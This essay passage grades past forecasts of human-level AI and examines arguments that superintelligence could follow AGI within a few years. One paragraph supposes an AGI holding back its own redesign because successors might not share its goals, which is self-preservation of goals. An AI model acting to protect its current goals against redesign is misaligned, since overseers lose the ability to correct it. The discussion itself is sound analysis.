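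Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found that the data set had no column for expertise. The column they had used apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument, so an expert who gave reasons could be classed as a non-expert. Goertzel was classed as a non-expert, the journalist Darrach as an expert, and Kurzweil as both. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations.

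| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but AGI researchers chose the nearer range twice as often as other AI researchers. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought AGI was near. The table cannot show which explanation is right, because no forecast of human-level AI had yet come true.

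The 2029 forecasts are a poor fit for the saying that AI is always twenty years away, which people often use against those who expect it soon. Kurzweil's date was thirty years away when he chose it, and Goertzel's was five or six years away in 2024. The surveys fit the saying better. The AI Impacts respondents put HLMI 24 years ahead in 2023, and the expert panel put AGI 24 years ahead in 2026. That may be a coincidence, but these later dates could come from the same habit that produced earlier failed forecasts.

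Armstrong and Sotala had good reasons to expect poor forecasts from everyone. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do the same task many times and quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters learn this the next day, but someone who predicts AGI in 2045 may retire before finding out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", steady work by many people, from insight. Computer prices depend on grind and follow a fairly smooth curve. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone could estimate when it would be solved.

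### Kurzweil's grades

Kurzweil has published long lists of predictions with dates, which most forecasters avoid doing. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total.

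Kurzweil rated 12 of his predictions "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two. He argued that a short delay should not count against him because he had made his predictions by decade. For example, he had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM planned to start one in 2012.

He also interpreted his own words generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their blouses. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked that correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. When he assessed his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies,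 he counted each processor core as a separate computer.

Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade predictions from the same book. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, from a website that rewards volunteers with points, rated them more harshly. Years later, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019.

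| Graders | Predictions for | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Kurzweil's allowance for late predictions explains only a small part of the difference. If the 12 late predictions counted as wrong, he would still have 115 correct out of 147, or 78%. How the graders divided the text also matters, because one failed idea can produce several false statements. But even if all 25 of Armstrong's extra statements were false, Kurzweil would have 115 out of 172, or 67%. That is still 25 percentage points above the first group of volunteers' figure, so most of the gap must come from how people interpreted the predictions and what they knew about the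 technology of 2009.

Kurzweil could fairly say that some volunteers had not heard of the latest products. But he tended to count a product as common if it existed at all, and he had more to gain from the result than the volunteers did. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* noted that his enterprises depended on the credibility of his vision. One of them, Singularity University, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course.

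A low score does not mean that Kurzweil was a bad forecaster, because many of his predictions were specific and surprising, and these are much harder to get right than predictions that things will stay the same. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

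Kurzweil's worst failures for 2019 concerned virtual reality. He claimed that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and all the volunteers who graded this claim rejected it. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought Kurzweil had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation, than on hardware and biology. That is encouraging for his 2029 forecast, which is mainly about software.

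In a 2001 essay, Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He now expects this between 2029 and 2035, at least 18 years later than he first predicted. The same delay would move his date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2047. But he has kept the 2029 date since 1999, and by 2026 AI had fulfilled far more of his predictions than medicine had.

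Kurzweil wrote that if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033, he would lose his bet with Mitch Kapor, but his vision would still be "essentially correct". By that standard, his forecast covers the years up to about 2033.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts are easier to grade because they mostly concern numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the newsletter or posts of its organiser, AI Digest. As a group they expected rapid progress, with half predicting HLMI by 2030.

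| What they predicted | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
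| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, except that they underestimated Cybench by 20 points. Some of these predictions were easier than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was still open. The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, although few people were more optimistic about AI. They also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did.

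Broader groups of forecasters were also too pessimistic about the benchmarks. Benjamin Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd reports that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then.

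Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He did not know whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last, and he misjudged the shape of the curve that benchmark scores follow over time. On many benchmarks, the odds of solving a problem, s / (1 − s) for a score of s, grow by a roughly constant factor each year. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will therefore make forecasts that are much too low in the middle of the curve.

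FrontierMath illustrates both problems. If one takes 2% as the score at the start of 2025, the odds grew 34-fold that year. Another nine months at that rate would give 91%, close to the actual 94%, whereas a straight line would give 70%. But if one starts from o3's 24%, the odds only doubled in 2025 and the same method gives 55%, so a forecaster would have needed the right starting score as well as the right formula.

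The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a similar error in spring 2026, when it expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, that was almost 90% of the growth the experts had expected over eight months. One unusually strong model caused the jump, so progress may not have continued at that pace.

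Most of these forecasters had expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, and Todd found that they were right about this.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The largest known error is from December 2024, when AI researchers predicted that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars each. AI solved such a problem in less than two years.

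The Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI solved in September 2026, concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The European Mathematical Society called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), and noted that mathematicians and AI models had worked on it together. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem for which nobody could predict when it would be solved.

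In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that the Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the proof.

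Other forecasters did better than the surveyed researchers but still expected the breakthrough to take longer than it did. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 17 people had a median forecast of December 2035, though their question required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Under those rules, a result that Alpöge found with Claude might not count. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

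An event given a 10% chance can happen without proving the forecast wrong, because one in ten such events should happen. The survey's forecast of 2054 is harder to defend. Researchers in the 2023 survey had forecast HLMI, which covers every task, for 2047. If both forecasts were right, AI would surpass mathematicians at all their work seven years before it solved a famous problem in mathematics. The respondents were different people, but their answers suggest that researchers had a poor idea of which tasks would be hard for machines.

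The success in mathematics is therefore ambiguous evidence about AGI. Researchers may have underestimated AI in general, in which case the 2047 forecast is also too late. Or they may have overestimated how hard mathematics would be for a machine that can check its own proofs, and the harder jobs are still to come. Both are probably true to some extent.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop, which makes its forecast unusually easy to compare with events. The AI Futures Project measures the pace of real progress by comparing how long reality and the scenario take to reach the same value. If a model in the scenario reaches some score after 12 months and real models need 16, the pace is 12/16, or 75%. In August 2026 the group estimated that AI progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending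 on which measures it included and how it combined them.

AI 2027 correctly predicted rapid coding automation in early 2026. It expected Chinese AI to be about six months behind, and on one benchmark index the gap was about four months. It underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

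They also made several clear mistakes. In the scenario, the Chinese government has combined the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. They expected the leading American companies to have better security than they do. Their largest numerical error was about public attention, which had barely risen in the poll they had chosen to measure it. They had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began.

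The scenario's writers graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did. They have been more open about their errors than he has, and most of their measures are numbers that others can check. But they chose the measures, and in August they dropped some older predictions and left out one about Chinese computing power for lack of data, so the range of 70% to 90% is less certain than it looks.

The estimate also quickly became outdated. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. So the scenario, which had been too fast on most measures in August, was now too slow on the measure that matters most to its story. If METR's estimate is right, the average pace of the past is a poor guide to the next year.

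### Company leaders and missed deadlines

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Four had missed their deadlines:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
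- Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

One in five is a much worse record than Todd's assessment suggests, since he concluded that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The two assessments differ mainly in their rules. The Ledger collects the most prominent predictions and counts a late success as a failure, while Todd asks how late the events were. By Kurzweil's rules, Altman's prediction would probably count as essentially correct, since coding agents spread through software companies in early 2026. Musk's prediction, which is the most like a forecast of AGI, would not count as essentially correct.

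### What the record says about 2029

Taken alone, the long history of failure would make AGI by 2029 unlikely. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that something will happen in the next m years, after n years without it, is m / (n + m + 1). AI research began in earnest 70 years ago, so the chance for 2027 to 2029 is 3 / 74, or about 4%. This estimate ignores everything people have learned about AI since then. A much higher estimate needs to be based on evidence about present systems, and Simon's mistake in 1965 does little to weaken that evidence.

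The recent successes do not directly support a forecast of AGI by 2029 either. In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. If both groups expected the same results, we cannot use those results to tell which group is right about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree less about future benchmark scores than about how much those scores matter. Benchmark forecasters also get feedback every few months and can improve, as Todd did when he corrected his two mistakes, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AGI.

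The experts' forecasting errors weaken the case for their later dates. The panel that put AGI in 2050 also greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and software. But a modest correction would not bring its date to 2029. In May 2026, the panel's date was about 24 years away. For AGI to arrive by the end of 2029, less than four years away, progress would have to be almost seven times as fast as the panel expected. If it were twice as fast, AGI would arrive in about 2038.

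The choice of questions limits all of these comparisons. Forecasters prefer questions that a computer can score, and AI is easiest to train on the same kind of task. AI's lead over the forecasts is therefore largest in mathematics and programming, and nobody has a similar record of forecasts for teaching a class or running a small business. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on the rules of their bet in advance, but someone grading a looser 2029 forecast could choose the definition of AGI afterwards.

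A forecaster who always says "soon" will also be right eventually. If someone says every year from 2006 that AGI is at most ten years away, and it arrives in 2029, the 13 forecasts from 2006 to 2018 will have been wrong and all the later ones right, even though the forecaster learned nothing in between. Until 2018, Goertzel's dates moved later roughly as fast as time passed, so AGI in 2029 would vindicate his recent forecasts more than his method. Kurzweil would deserve more credit because he chose one date thirty years in advance and kept it. Even so, the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected were spread so widely that, whenever AGI arrives, somebody will probably have named a year close to it.

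## Why might superintelligence follow human-level AGI within a few years?

Forecasters can compare a date for AGI with past progress, but nobody has observed a transition from AGI to superintelligence. The case for a fast one therefore depends on reasoning about what a human-level AGI could do. Loosemore and Goertzel make this case in a 2011 essay. They give good reasons to expect AGI to speed up AI research, but they don't show that superintelligence would follow within the few years that Goertzel now predicts.

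### The argument step by step

The essay starts from the assumption that an AGI exists and asks what would happen next. The argument has five premises.

1. The first AGI can compete with the best human intellects and understands its own design well enough to improve it.
2. Its owners can copy it, together with everything it has learned. Human experts need decades of training and cannot pass their skills on whole, but one AGI that has mastered a field can become a community of experts at once.
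3. The AGI can run faster than a brain, so even a mind no deeper than a human one could do years of thinking in days.
4. The copies work on AI research and produce better AGIs, which are better at AI research in turn.
5. No obstacle stops this process before AI reaches 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

Loosemore and Goertzel write human-level intelligence as 1H, and their target is 100 to 1,000 times that level, or 100H to 1,000H. They deliberately leave out their own ideas about how to build an AGI, so the argument does not depend on Goertzel's Hyperon design.

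Loosemore and Goertzel call self-understanding the one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion. Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, disputed this in a reply printed with the 2012 version of their essay. He wrote that people might build an AGI without understanding how it works, especially if it is a neural network, and that the AGI may not understand itself either. Bishop was right about the technology, since developers train today's language models without being able to explain fully how the models reach their answers.

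The argument can survive this objection with a weaker premise, that an AGI could do AI research as well as human researchers do. Researchers have improved neural networks for years by changing the data, training method or architecture and testing the result. An AGI could improve its successors in the same way, without special insight into itself. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) likewise uses "self-improvement" only to mean that AI contributes to a process that produces better AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, that recursive self-improvement depends on a system's capacity for self-reference, and examines what would make improvements compound instead of degenerate. Degeneration is a real danger for an AGI with poor judgement, which could mistake a spurious gain for a real one and build that mistake into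 its successor.

The premise about copying is easier to accept, since copying a trained model requires only a file transfer and enough hardware to run it. But it is unclear how much research the copies would add. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, defends the possibility of an intelligence explosion. An online critic of the paper objected that identical copies share the same ideas and blind spots, so a company staffed only by them would produce groupthink.

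Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining a researcher called Ava who can be copied. A company that keeps hiring engineers has to accept less and less talented ones, while every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain in a new speciality. The critic agreed that a few copies would increase output roughly in proportion, so they disagree about what happens with thousands. Developers could reduce the problem by training different versions of the AGI, though this would be slower than simply copying one.

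### The limits that Loosemore and Goertzel answer

Most of the obstacles in the essay come from a list Anders Sandberg posted to a mailing list in January 2011. Loosemore and Goertzel answer seven objections, some much better than others.

**Investment.** A weak economy might leave too little money for AGI development. "Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable" (2011) argues that companies and governments would pay almost anything to develop a working AGI, partly for profit and partly for fear that a rival would do it first. The paper concedes that investors showed little interest in AGI at the time. Investors have since put enormous sums into AI without waiting for a human-level system, which supports its argument.

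**Quantum effects.** If human-level intelligence needed a quantum computer, they say, engineers would have to develop one, and the explosion would come a little later. They see no evidence that the brain is a quantum computer. The objection mostly concerns whether people can build an AGI at all, so it no longer applies once an AGI is running on ordinary chips.

Waiting for messages over limited bandwidth seems unlikely to slow AGIs much, because researchers can divide most problems into parts and work on them separately. Bandwidth inside a single AGI is a more serious worry. If every item in its working memory had to connect to every other, doubling the memory would roughly quadruple the connections. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that this could restrict how deeply an AGI thinks, but they expect AGI to become much faster before the restriction matters.

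**The speed of light** limits how quickly signals can cross a large machine. The reply is that neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, so a machine with the brain's design but electronic parts could be 1,000 times faster before this limit became a problem. The brain would already be near the limit only if evolution had happened to produce a design that silicon could not speed up.

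That argument is persuasive about brains, but the first AGI will already run on chips that switch billions of times a second, and it may need all that speed to reach human level. In that case, its performance would already include silicon's thousandfold speed advantage over neurons, so that advantage could not provide a further gain.

An AGI that needs a world-class supercomputer would be hard to copy. Loosemore and Goertzel estimate that a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines in a couple of years, but not a million. They accept that this would slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion, but argue that hardware would become cheaper and the explosion would happen anyway. Their argument addresses whether an explosion is possible, but not whether it would take three years or thirty.

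**Software complexity.** Even an AGI might find its own software too complicated to improve. They reply that it could "always leave the software alone and develop faster hardware". They treat this as a safe fallback, but it depends on the slowest part of the process, since faster chips require testing new materials, building equipment and constructing factories. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that the most advanced transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. An AGI might get around these difficulties with better designs, but the argument would then depend on the reply to the remaining objection, that experiments are slow.

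### Would talent and experiments run out together?

Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledge that some experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. But they observe that companies complain about a shortage of good researchers, not about how long experiments take. If experiments were also already as fast as possible, science would have hit two separate limits at once, which they consider too great a coincidence. They conclude that more scientists would find faster ways to experiment and that the real speed limit is still far off.

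However, a laboratory can easily be short of both staff and equipment without any coincidence, because a sensible one divides its budget so that another dollar spent on either is worth about as much. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computers for 100 experiments at a time, and its managers would like more of both. If they suddenly had 100,000 researchers, 99,900 of them would have nothing to run. The earlier shortage of talent is therefore weak evidence of how useful the last 99,000 would be.

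The coincidence argument also supports only a modest conclusion. It may show that experiments could be somewhat faster than they are now, but premise five needs research to become 100 to 1,000 times faster. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and an AGI thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / 1,000).

| Share of the project's time spent thinking | How much faster the whole project goes |
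|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times |

A project that spends 10% of its time waiting for experiments cannot go more than ten times as fast unless that waiting time also shrinks. Thorstad uses the same reasoning, from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single bottleneck that is hard to remove could slow self-improvement.

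The best reply is that a more intelligent scientist can spend less time waiting for experiments. A better scientist chooses more informative experiments, abandons hopeless ones earlier and sometimes replaces a slow test with a quick one. Loosemore and Goertzel imagine an AGI that learns from tiny experiments what people now learn by waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. If an AGI needed only a tenth of the experiments, the 90% project would go about 92 times as fast, instead of ten times. So the objection does not rule out an explosion, but its size depends on how far thought can replace experiment, which Loosemore and Goertzel do not estimate.

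### Where "a few years" would have to come from

Loosemore and Goertzel are uncertain how fast the transition would be. They write that the first AGI might take two months to double its intelligence if it ran on ordinary computers, or five years if it needed expensive, unusual hardware whose owners moved slowly. They would call even a century-long increase in intelligence an explosion, so their conclusion could be true even if Goertzel's forecast of a few years was badly wrong.

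Going from 1H to 1,000H takes about ten doublings. The total time depends on how long the first doubling takes and on whether later ones take more or less time.

| Each doubling takes | Time to 1,000H if the first takes two months | Time to 1,000H if the first takes five years | Longest first doubling that reaches 1,000H in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 4 months | 10 years | 18 months |
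| 20% less time than the one before | 9 months | 22 years | 8 months |
| The same time | 20 months | 50 years | 3.6 months |
| 20% more time than the one before | 4.3 years | 130 years | 1.4 months |

The forecast of "a few years" therefore depends on several assumptions that the essay does not defend. The first AGI must be cheap enough to run in large numbers. Its first doubling must take months, not years, unless later doublings become much faster. The difficulty of finding further improvements must not grow much faster than the AGIs' ability to find them. Most of the gain must come from software or existing chips, because building new factories would take up much of that time.

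Each cycle of improvement also has to be short. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a cycle the generation time and argues that growth would stop accelerating once developers could no longer shorten it. If training and testing each new AGI took six months, there would be six generations in three years. Each would have to be more than three times as capable as the last to reach 1,000H, or a little over twice as capable to reach 100H.

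In his 2024 talk, Goertzel added the caveat that a conservative AGI might hold back its own development. An AGI that valued its current goals could have good reason to do this, since a redesigned successor might not share them. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that a lack of motivation in people or machines was the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. He thought humans might design AI to be reluctant to create successors, or AI might conclude that successors were against its interests.

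If several companies had their own AGIs, one cautious AGI would not be enough to prevent a fast takeoff, because a less cautious competitor could go ahead unless the cautious AGIs were already powerful enough to restrain it. Caution would also have to last through every generation, since a single reckless successor could end it. The proviso is therefore a good reason to doubt that a takeoff must be fast, but not to expect a slow one.

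### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three stages. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His definition of AI is much less demanding than Loosemore and Goertzel's definition of AGI, so he needs a separate argument that AI will lead to AI+.

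That argument depends on how people first produce AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get something more intelligent. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve it to have more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent than the original. By contrast, developers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Language models come from machine learning, so the development of AI since 2010 has supported his argument on this point.

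Chalmers's argument that AI+ will lead to AI++ relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, AI reaches 100 times its starting level after 49 generations and 1,000 times after 73. Completing 73 generations in three years would require a new one about every 15 days.

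The thesis could fail if returns diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%. Even if these gains continued forever, AI would never get more than about 21% above its starting point. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad rightly finds this weak. It is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries remained, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

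However, Chalmers's argument also works if the ability that amplifies itself is narrower than general intelligence, such as programming, provided that other abilities improve along with it. An AI that became a superb programmer might remain a poor diplomat, but it could perhaps build another AI that was good at diplomacy. This is close to Dwarkesh Patel's argument that automated AI researchers would find a way to give AI the abilities it still lacks.

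Chalmers is more careful about timing than Goertzel. He expects each step after AI to take no more than decades, though he calls "within years" not unreasonable. He expects speed because AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain, but this argument has the same weakness as Loosemore and Goertzel's comparison of silicon with neurons. Although he found a rapid takeoff plausible, he thought an early AGI unlikely, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

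Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expresses the question as a ratio, which Thorstad reproduces:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

The speed of takeoff depends on the ratio of optimisation power, which is design effort adjusted for its quality, to recalcitrance, which is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. AI that does AI research raises optimisation power, but recalcitrance rises as the easy ideas run out. Takeoff is fast only if optimisation power rises sufficiently faster than recalcitrance, and the disagreement is over whether it will.

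If optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps quite slowly. Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its starting level in just under 18 months, so this assumption alone is enough to produce a transition within Goertzel's "few years".

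Bostrom used the history of computing to argue that a system becomes easier to improve as its capacity grows. If constant human effort doubles capacity every 18 months, going from 2 to 4 units takes the same time as going from 1 to 2, although the gain is twice as large, so each unit has become half as difficult to add. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because by 2014 chip companies needed 18 times as much research to keep up the pace of 1971. He adds that putting 33 million times as many transistors on a chip did not make computers 33 million times as intelligent. These are strong objections to Bostrom's assumption about difficulty, but they don't refute his formula, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system.

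### Four routes in *From AGI to ASI*

Goertzel, Chalmers and Bostrom all base their arguments mainly on AI improving AI. Genewein and colleagues, including Shane Legg, describe this as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence and expect developers to pursue all four in parallel.

- **Scale.** Developers use more computing power and data to train larger models, or to run existing models for longer and in greater numbers.
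- **New methods.** Researchers replace the present way of building AI with a better one, for example one that needs far less data.
- **Groups of AGIs.** Many AGIs divide up work as a company or a research institute does, and the group achieves what no member could.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI does more and more AI research and so speeds up its own development.

Scaling up computing power could also lead from AGI to superintelligence, even if the AGI doesn't redesign itself. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10-fold, or a thousandfold in three years. Even if spending stopped growing, they would expect the cost of running a given AI to fall about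 fourfold a year, so the same budget could run 64 times as many copies after three years.

A thousand times as much computing could allow a company to run millions of human-level AGIs, each much faster than a person, though it would not make a single AI a thousand times as intelligent. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that such a population of AGIs amounted to superintelligence, even if no member were a genius. They do not know which problems this would work for. A thousand mathematicians can examine a thousand separate cases at once, but they can't necessarily finish a proof sooner if each step depends on the last.

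They also distinguish three ways in which AI can contribute to its own improvement. It can write better code and design better chips, which they compare to genetic evolution. It can produce proofs, tools and training data that later systems use, much as human culture passes on knowledge. Specialised AIs can also save resources by dividing up work, then use those resources to specialise further. Only the first way closely resembles Loosemore and Goertzel's AGI working in a laboratory. AI already contributes in the second way, since developers train new models on text that older models wrote.

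Genewein and colleagues doubt that the arrival of AGI would be a single step change. If progress keeps accelerating, they expect a series of transformations as AI makes breakthroughs in one field after another. This seems right, because AI's abilities are so uneven that by the time it matches people at everything, it will be far ahead of them at many things.

Their definitions also make their scenario hard to compare with Goertzel's. Their AGI only has to match the median person on most cognitive tasks, while their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts who have worked on one problem for ten years, in a tenth of the time or less. Loosemore and Goertzel measure takeoff from a later point, so they would count the same events as a shorter takeoff.

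### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but sees no good reason to expect its progress to keep accelerating until it is hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. Rapid growth often ends early. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion.

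Thorstad expects AI to slow down mainly because ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the careless fish near the surface quickly and later catches take hours or days. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problem is equally difficult whoever works on it.

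The most convincing reply is that even though research gets harder, the number of researchers could grow faster than the difficulty, so research output could still rise. The effort needed for chip research rose eighteenfold over 43 years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

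The chip figures illustrate how the two effects might compare. If capacity doubled every two years, an eighteenfold increase in research effort over 43 years means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose AI became harder to improve at the same rate, and each doubling of its capability also doubled the output of AI researchers. Each doubling would then take 43% less time than the last. But if each doubling raised research output by only 10%, the next would take about 4% more time, and progress would gradually slow. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends not only on diminishing returns but also on how much research output rises with capability, which can't be estimated from the history of chips.

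Thorstad has evidence that it could be low. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. This is less damaging than it sounds, because whether gains are linear depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers admits that a change of scale can make an explosion appear or disappear. The useful measure for this argument is how much faster AI research goes, which chess ratings don't measure.

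Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His objections are therefore stronger against Loosemore and Goertzel's 1,000H than against a superintelligence that is clearly, but not astronomically, better than the best humans. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson draw a similar distinction between a strong version of the singularity hypothesis and a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce large changes in a short time.

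Thorstad is right that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to support it with evidence. But he sets a very high standard because he considers sustained accelerating growth extraordinary. That standard is reasonable for growth with no foreseeable end, but less so for three years of unusually fast progress in a field where efficiency, spending and hardware have all grown exponentially for a decade.

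### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmarks, made a different objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that it is always adapted to particular problems. A child who grew up without human company would not invent language or mathematics, however good the child's brain was. Most of what people can do comes from books, tools, institutions and other people.

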